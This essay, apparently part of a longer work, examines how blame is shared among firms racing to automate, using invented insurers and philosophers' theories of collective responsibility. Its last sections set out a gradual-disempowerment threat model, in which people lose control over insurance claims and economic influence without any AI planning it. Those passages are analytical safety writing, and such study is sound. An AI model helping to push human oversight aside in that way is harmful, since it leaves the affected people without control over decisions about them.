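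Suppose ten insurers could keep their assessors if they all did so, but none could do it alone. All ten automate, and each blames the other nine. If none of them would have joined an agreement to keep assessors, none has this excuse. If only one was ready to join, that insurer has the excuse and is less to blame than the others, even though all ten did the same thing.

The excuse also depends on how many partners a firm needs. If five insurers acting together are enough and four are ready, a fifth can't excuse itself by pointing to five others that aren't interested.

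Any firm can say it would refuse automation if the others did, so we need evidence that it means it. The firm could publicly offer to refuse if a stated number of others join, keep enough trained staff to honour that offer, or support a law that binds everyone. In a race like the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where each firm would gain by breaking its promise, supporting an enforceable rule is better evidence than making a promise. A firm that promises to refuse but lobbies against the rule probably hopes to be the only one that automates.

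Firms can also show willingness by taking smaller joint steps. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that leading AI companies could avoid a race to the bottom by coordinating and collaborating on safety research. A company that refused even this kind of cooperation would be less believable if it said only its rivals' unwillingness kept it from slowing down.

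Even a willing firm may have some reason to refuse alone. Woodard (2003) argues in *Group-Based Reasons for Action* that people can have a reason to do their part in a worthwhile joint action even when the others won't do theirs. This is compatible with Goodin's excuse, because a reason can be outweighed. An insurer that would lose only a little profit by refusing alone should perhaps do so, but it would be harsh to blame one that automated because refusing alone would have bankrupted it and achieved nothing.

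### What Marx's preface excuses

Readers sometimes think Marx excused capitalists altogether. In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, he wrote that he treated individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". He added that his approach could "less than any other" hold individuals responsible for the social relations that had made them what they were, however far they might rise above those relations in their own minds.

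In the preface, Marx says only that individuals aren't responsible for the *relations*, such as the existence of competition or of a class with nothing to sell but its labour. They may still be responsible for what they do within those relations. Marx accused the silk manufacturers of lying about child labour, which would make little sense if competition excused everything. In the same preface, he praised England's factory inspectors for their competence and impartiality, and explained that he had devoted so much space to factory legislation because other nations could learn from it.

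Cohen's conclusion that individual workers are free to leave their class is consistent with this narrower reading. If individuals often have a way out, the existence of a structure doesn't explain why a particular person stayed. An insurer isn't to blame if its market has room for only five firms with human assessors, but it may be to blame for automating while one of those five places was empty.

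Schmidt notes in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* that Cohen rejected using his point to blame workers for their own position, because workers who could each have left still have a complaint about being unable to leave together. Firms can make a similar complaint about a market with room for only some of them to refuse automation. But a worker who stays in her class doesn't usually harm anyone, whereas an insurer that automates may harm its claimants. The insurer, unlike the worker, therefore has to answer for automating when it could have refused.

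### Which excuse fits which pattern

The strength of each excuse depends on whether a firm could have refused alone and whether all the firms could have refused together.

| Pattern | "We were forced" | "It made no difference" | "Someone worse would have replaced us" | "The others were unwilling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | Not available | Weak | Not available | Not available |
| Locked room | Not available while a place is open, strong once all are taken | Weak while a place is open | Only once all places are taken | Not available |
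| Race | Strong for a firm that would fail alone | Weak if others are close to being able to refuse, otherwise moderate | Moderate, if the firm really is more careful | Strong if the firm was ready to join |
| Closed door | Strong | Fairly strong | Moderate, if the firm really is more careful | Not available |

Other firms' unwillingness to refuse automation excuses a firm only in a race, where it needs them to refuse too. With an open door, the firm can refuse alone, and with a closed door, it couldn't refuse even if others joined it. In a locked room, a firm can refuse only if most of its rivals don't, so it can hardly complain that they were unwilling to join it.

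Even when a firm can't refuse automation and survive, "it made no difference" is never a complete excuse for automating. An insurer that keeps its assessors for another year before it fails gives its customers another year of human decisions. That has some value, though it may not be worth the jobs lost when the insurer closes.

### Three insurers

Alder, an invented insurer, would have a profit margin of 12% with software and 9% with human assessors, so it automates. It wasn't forced to. If it had refused, its customers would have kept their human decisions and nobody would have taken its place. Nor did it need any other insurer's help to refuse. If automating wronged its claimants, Alder has no excuse, though it might still have a justification, such as using the savings to offer cheaper policies to people who couldn't otherwise afford insurance.

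Birch loses £4 million a year with assessors and has £2 million left, so it will run out of money in six months. Software would let it break even. Birch has a strong case, provided that it automated because of the losses. But suppose that two years earlier, when its managers already expected a price war, it paid its shareholders a £10 million dividend. That money would have kept the assessors for another two and a half years. Birch may have had no acceptable alternative by the time it dismissed them, but still be to blame for putting itself in that position. If Birch is in a race, we should also ask whether it offered to refuse automation together with other firms while it could still afford to wait.

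Cedar keeps its assessors and takes the last of five places in its market for such insurers, signing up the remaining 100,000 customers willing to pay for a human decision. A competitor, Dogwood, wanted to do the same and now can't. In Cohen's room, leaving is what Schmidt calls "morally costly", because it locks nine other people in for good. Dogwood loses only some business, which is much less serious, and 100,000 people get a human decision they might not otherwise have had. Cedar therefore doesn't need an excuse for taking the place, though it would need one for using unfair means to keep others out, such as paying the country's only training college to turn away its competitors' staff.

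By taking the last place, Cedar also gives Dogwood an excuse for automating that it lacked before, as long as Dogwood's only alternatives are bad enough. An insurer that automated while that place was open can't use this excuse. It might say that it left the place for someone else, but that defence works only if it had reason to think someone else would take it. In Cohen's original story, all ten people could offer the same defence, even though nobody leaves the room.

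### Hiding automation and dropping safeguards

Even when competitive pressure excuses a firm for automating, it excuses only what the pressure required. Suppose Birch saves £4.2 million a year by dismissing its assessors. Three people with the power to hear appeals and reverse decisions would cost £150,000, which Birch could pay and still break even. If it closes the appeals desk as well, the threat of bankruptcy excuses the dismissals but not the closure. Birch also cannot claim that the closure made no difference, because each wrongful rejection that the three would have reversed harms a particular person.

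Having people closely check every claim could cost nearly as much as the assessors did, so an insurer in Birch's position might be excused for not doing it. It would be much harder to excuse the insurer for not giving claimants anyone to write to.

Concealment is usually harder still to excuse, because telling customers that software decides their claims costs almost nothing. A firm that keeps quiet for fear of losing customers is keeping them by denying them a choice they would want to make. The fear has some basis, since about half of customers in Gartner's survey said they would consider leaving a company over AI in customer service. Claimants who don't know that software rejected their claims are also less likely to challenge the decision.

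When firms are racing to automate, secrecy also harms other firms. Insurers that would refuse automation together need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement. A firm that secretly automates makes this harder to tell, which gives its rivals a reason not to refuse. Their unwillingness is then a weak excuse for that firm's own automation.

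## Who answers for a result no single firm could prevent

Every firm in an industry may have a partial excuse for automating. If so, people whose insurance claims are no longer under human control would have a serious complaint but nobody obvious to take it to.

### Strangers in a subway car

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for anything. She imagined seven people in a subway car. One of them beats and strangles the smallest to death over about five minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have without serious injury. Held thought the five were responsible for failing to act as a group, although they were strangers and had no leader.

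It is obvious what to do in the subway car, but in other cases people have to agree on a plan before anyone can usefully act. Held argued that each person may then be responsible for not helping to organise the group, even if none is responsible for failing to do what an organised group would have done. Ten insurers racing to automate are in a similar position. Any of them could call a meeting, even though none can keep a whole country's claims under human control by itself.

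Held also thought that a collection's responsibility falls on every member, though perhaps unequally. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with the example of a passenger who calls the police and asks the others to help her stop the attack. Nobody joins her, so the passengers fail to act together, but she isn't to blame at all. Schmid concludes that the failure can belong to the whole group if its members are jointly aware of it, while the blame falls on those who refused.

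Other philosophers deny that an unorganised group can have duties. Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only a group with enough structure to act can have a duty to act. When no such group exists, individuals may have "collectivisation duties" to take steps towards forming one. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, summarises Collins's later book as arguing that a group needs a decision-making procedure before it can bear duties.

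The insurance industry fails that test unless it has something like a trade association that can bind its members. Without one, saying that the industry should keep people in charge of claims places a demand on nobody. Each of the ten insurers' boards can still act on a demand to help set up a body that can bind them all. Held and Collins therefore agree about what each insurer should do, even though they disagree about whether the group has duties. If the insurers don't organise, we still need to know which of them is responsible for the result.

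### Any three of ten

Suppose a country loses human control over its insurance claims once three of its ten insurers automate, because the software's judgments then become the standard that everyone follows. All ten automate. If any one of them had refused, the loss would still have happened, since preventing it would have taken eight refusals. So if a cause is something without which the result wouldn't have happened, no insurer caused the loss.

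That conclusion is hard to accept. If exactly three insurers had automated, each of them could have prevented the loss by refusing, so each would clearly have been a cause. It would be strange if seven more insurers could absolve the first three by automating too.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use a test from legal theory that avoids this problem. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some set of conditions that actually occurred was enough for the result but would not have been enough without that act. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though any two of them could have lifted it and none could have done so alone. Each walker is a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three contributed to the rescue, even though any one of them could have been absent.

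The same reasoning applies to the insurers. Three of them, A, B and C, are together enough to end human control, but B and C are not enough without A, so A is a cause. Ten insurers form 120 different sets of three, and each insurer belongs to 36 of them. An insurer that refused would belong to no set of three that automated, so it could have avoided contributing to the loss even though it couldn't have prevented it.

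### A real chance to avoid contributing

A firm can contribute to a result without being responsible for it. For responsibility, Braham and van Hees also require that the firm chose autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They interpret this as an opportunity to avoid contributing, even if the firm couldn't have prevented the result. Suppose two snipers shoot the same person at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper couldn't have saved the victim but is responsible because he could have avoided being one of the killers.

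Braham and van Hees define an option's "avoidance potential" as the number of realistic combinations of the other parties' choices in which that option would not contribute to the result. On their account, a party is responsible if it contributed and had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. Suppose each of ten insurers earns more by automating, whatever its rivals do. For each insurer, the only realistic combination is then that the other nine automate. Automating scores 0 and refusing scores 1, so each insurer that automates is responsible if refusing was a reasonable thing to ask of it.

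Braham and van Hees leave the question of what is reasonable to a separate moral theory, but they give the example of farmers who together overgraze a common pasture. It may be reasonable to expect a farmer to graze fewer cows, but not to graze none if his family would starve. This condition serves much the same purpose as Cohen's requirement of an acceptable alternative. Suppose four of the ten insurers would go bankrupt by refusing, while the other six would only earn less. If bankruptcy is too much to ask, only the six are responsible. They can't excuse themselves by saying that the four would have ended human control anyway.

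If refusing alone would have bankrupted each of the ten firms, nobody is responsible on this account. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Their simplest example is two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, since neither had a choice that was less likely to lead to it. Braham and van Hees also cite a more serious case from the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes a coordination problem among sharecroppers in India as one source of their poverty.

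A void can disappear when we consider earlier choices. A committee member who voted against a decision might still be responsible for it, because the vote couldn't have taken place if she hadn't agreed to join the committee. Similarly, the insurers may have had no reasonable alternative on the day they dismissed their assessors. But suppose that two years earlier one of them had proposed a binding agreement that needed eight members, and six had ignored it. Any three refusals were enough to block the agreement, so each of the six belonged to a set of three that blocked it. If joining would have been reasonable, those six are responsible for the agreement's failure.

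Even an organised group can reach a decision that all its members oppose. Philip Pettit describes three employees who will accept a pay cut to fund a safety device if majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the cut, yet every claim passes by two votes to one. Pettit thinks only the group can be blamed. Braham and van Hees reply that each employee could have voted against all three claims, so whether the employees can be blamed depends on whether we can reasonably expect people to vote against their beliefs. An insurer's board could approve automation in the same way, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible as well as its directors.

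People can also be responsible for different features of the same result. Suppose a hiring committee casts one vote each for Alice and Ben, who are theorists, and Charlie, who isn't. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. In Braham and van Hees's analysis, the member who voted for Alice is responsible for the choice of a theorist but not for the choice of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees prove that unless one person can dictate the outcome, no procedure can rule out both responsibility voids and such divided responsibility. Nobody dictates the outcome in a competitive market, so we shouldn't expect everyone who is responsible to be responsible for the same thing.

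### Being ready to join

Philosophers who think people should always bring about the best available outcome have particular trouble with a race, because each participant may do this and the group may still do badly. In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, Pinkert (2015) imagines two factory owners, Ann and Ben, who each employ 100 workers beside a river that supports 100 people who fish. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish. If only one factory produces cleanly, it can't compete and closes. The table gives the number of people who keep their livelihoods.

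| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

Each owner would pollute even if the other produced cleanly, and each knows this about the other. Ann or Ben would therefore only make things worse by switching alone. Pinkert concludes that neither acts wrongly by polluting. Each is at fault because they would have polluted even if the other had switched. If Ann were willing to produce cleanly and Ben weren't, she would still have to pollute to protect her workers, but only Ben would be at fault.

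Suppose people keep control only if eight of the ten insurers refuse automation, and only six are ready to refuse together. None of the other four can change the result alone, so each might say that its attitude makes no difference. By Pinkert's standard, all four are still at fault because each would automate even if seven others refused and its choice decided the result.

Pinkert tentatively adds that people should make their readiness known. For example, an arms dealer could sign a contract not to supply a warlord if a given number of other dealers sign too. Insurers could use a similar agreement that takes effect only when the eighth one signs. Where such an agreement is lawful and enforceable, a firm can't explain its refusal to sign by saying that acting alone would ruin it, because the agreement would never require it to act alone.

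Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, object that Pinkert's demands on what people do can conflict with his demands on what they are like. In their example, someone can save 19 children only by killing one, but the killing would damage her so badly that she would act wrongly in many other situations. An insurer might face a milder conflict if the money for keeping idle assessors ready could save other jobs today. This is a reason to limit how much readiness we ask of a firm, but it doesn't justify having none.

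Forcehimes and Semrau also ask how Ann and Ben became so unwilling. Ann can't justify her unwillingness by pointing to Ben's if he justifies his by pointing to hers. When two companies blame each other like this, we should look at what each did before it knew the other's intentions.

### What an unorganised group can do

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that a group can't have a duty to do something unless it is able to do it. On the usual understanding, someone is able to do something if they would probably succeed by trying, but it isn't clear what it would mean for an unorganised group to try. It also isn't enough that the group could produce the result by accident. If most of a cattle farm's customers happened to fall ill or travel in the same month, the farm might close, but this wouldn't show that the customers were able to close it together.

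Held's passengers are a harder case for Lawford-Smith's view, because they presumably all want the attack to stop and can see what to do. The main objection to her view is that people like that might act together quite reliably without a leader. She replies that we can explain such cases by saying each passenger should watch for chances to help and fit in with what the others do. Where it is less clear who should do what, she thinks people should form an organised group.

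Keeping human assessors is simple enough for insurers to copy from one another. But to keep a country's claims under human control, insurers, software suppliers and regulators would all have to do different things, so a shared wish to help is unlikely to be enough.

Lawford-Smith's approach may also leave part of the harm unaccounted for. In another of her examples, 100 people drop litter into a small lake on successive days, each with good reason to think nobody else is doing it, and the fish eventually die. She would blame each person for littering, but she accepts that this blame doesn't add up to blame for killing the fish. That seems fair to people who didn't know about each other, but too lenient for ten insurers that follow each other's plans closely.

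### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, thought people can be responsible for changing an unjust situation without being to blame for it. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She can't find an affordable home near her job, and she can't pay the deposit on the flat she eventually finds. The landlords, letting agents and employers may all have followed the rules and treated her decently, yet she may end up homeless.

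Young held that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce such situations shares a responsibility to work with others to change them. We can expect more from people who have more power over the situation, benefit more from it, have a stronger interest in changing it, or already belong to an organisation that could help. On this view, a large insurer would have more to do than a small one, and claimants would also have some responsibility because they have a strong interest in change.

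Martha Nussbaum objected that responsibility must eventually lead to blame. If people have a duty to change something and do nothing for years, they are surely to blame for those years. Nussbaum seems to be right, but we can still keep most of Young's view. An insurer may not be to blame for being in a race, but it can become blameworthy by making no effort to end it.

### Those who decide how many can refuse

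In Cohen's room, the jailer is responsible for the fact that only one person can leave, whatever the prisoners do. Markets seldom have an equivalent figure, but legislators, investors and large customers can affect how many firms are able to refuse automation.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies face income taxes, social security contributions and safety rules when they employ people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. Suppose an assessor costs an insurer £50,000 a year, including £8,000 in payroll tax, and untaxed software that does the same work costs £45,000. Without the tax, the assessor would cost £42,000, which is less than the software. The legislature could then change the tax so that every insurer could afford to refuse the software.

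A legislature can make decisions as a group, so it can have duties even on Collins's view. Its members can't excuse their votes by pointing out that the majority was larger than needed. Suppose 60 members of a 101-seat chamber vote down a rule that would have kept people in charge of insurance claims. Only 51 votes were needed, so no single vote changed the result, but each of the 60 belongs to some set of 51 that was just enough to defeat the rule. Legislators have a better excuse if foreign firms would have undercut every insurer that obeyed the rule.

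Investors who own shares across a whole industry have a financial reason to oppose a race to automate. In the example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that automates bears only a tenth of the sales the industry loses as a result. An investor with an equal stake in all ten firms shares in the entire loss, which is larger than the saving, so each firm that automates makes the investor poorer. An investor who presses every firm to automate faster therefore helps create a race they would be better off stopping. Competition law may limit how far the investor can coordinate the firms, but it doesn't require the investor to press them to automate.

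A large customer can make it viable for a firm to refuse automation. If an insurer with human assessors needs 100,000 policies to cover its costs, an employer that buys cover for 100,000 staff and insists on human assessors could keep one such insurer in business. If the employer insisted on the lowest price instead, it might cause the last such insurer to close.

Firms also influence the rules under which they compete. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still. A firm that helps defeat a common rule can't then use the lack of one as an excuse. Lobbying for a rule is better only if the rule would allow more firms to refuse automation, which a rule with high fixed costs might not.

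### Whether calling for limits is enough

Some firms keep automating while asking for limits on everyone, as the leaders of several AI companies did in 2026. There is a good case that such a firm has done its share. If it can't stop the race alone, trying to organise the others is the most useful thing it can do and is what Collins's collectivisation duty requires. Schmid doesn't blame the passenger who asks for help and gets none. If a firm ruined itself by refusing alone, a common rule would also lose a supporter, and legislators might then hear only from the rule's opponents.

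Unlike the passenger, who isn't hitting the victim, an insurer that automates while calling for limits contributes to the result it complains about. By Braham and van Hees's standard, it is responsible for that contribution if it had a reasonable alternative, whatever it says in public. Pinkert observes that the arms dealer's simplest way to show willingness not to sell weapons is to stop selling them. *Cooperation* (2024) argues that people who don't cooperate make an unfair exception of themselves by letting others solve the problem. A firm could reply that it would accept the same limits as everyone else, but others have little reason to believe this if the firm never does anything that costs it money.

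A firm can therefore make up for what it couldn't do alone by calling for limits on automation, but it is still responsible for any jobs it could have kept. If an insurer could afford to keep 10 of its 60 assessors, supporting a new law doesn't excuse it for dismissing those 10.

If another firm has already offered an agreement that takes effect once enough insurers sign, a firm that calls for limits but won't sign it has probably not done its share.

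### Harm from ordinary choices

Responsibility is hardest to assign when thousands of people contribute to a harm through choices that seem reasonable to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, without any AI system planning to take power. They note that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. In their view, institutions serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI makes people less necessary, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

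An invented example from insurance shows how this might happen. A student decides not to train as a claims assessor because software will probably do the job soon. The college closes the course for lack of students. An insurer that wants to hire assessors can't find any, so it buys software and employs a few people to check it. They find no mistakes for months, and the insurer removes them to save money, much as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) predicts companies will. The government now collects less tax from wages and more from insurers' profits, so ministers give more attention to insurers and less to claimants.

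No single person in this sequence seems to have done anything terrible. Braham and van Hees's test might identify thousands of contributors, but their 2009 account assumes that people know what would result from each combination of choices, which the student doesn't. Braham and van Hees also describe voids that arise because everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation, and this sequence could produce one. But people have less of an excuse once they have been warned. A minister who has read the argument and can change the tax on wages has little excuse for ignoring it, while the student could read it and still have no useful way to act on it.

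The argument may also be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite extensive automation. They expect AI to be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If people keep finding work that AI can't do as well or as cheaply, institutions will still need them. Identifiable culprits, such as companies that lobbied to weaken human control, would also be responsible for some of the harm.

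Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. Nobody is to blame for failing to carry out a plan that doesn't exist. But governments and large companies that know about the danger could pay people to look for one, and they would be to blame if they didn't.
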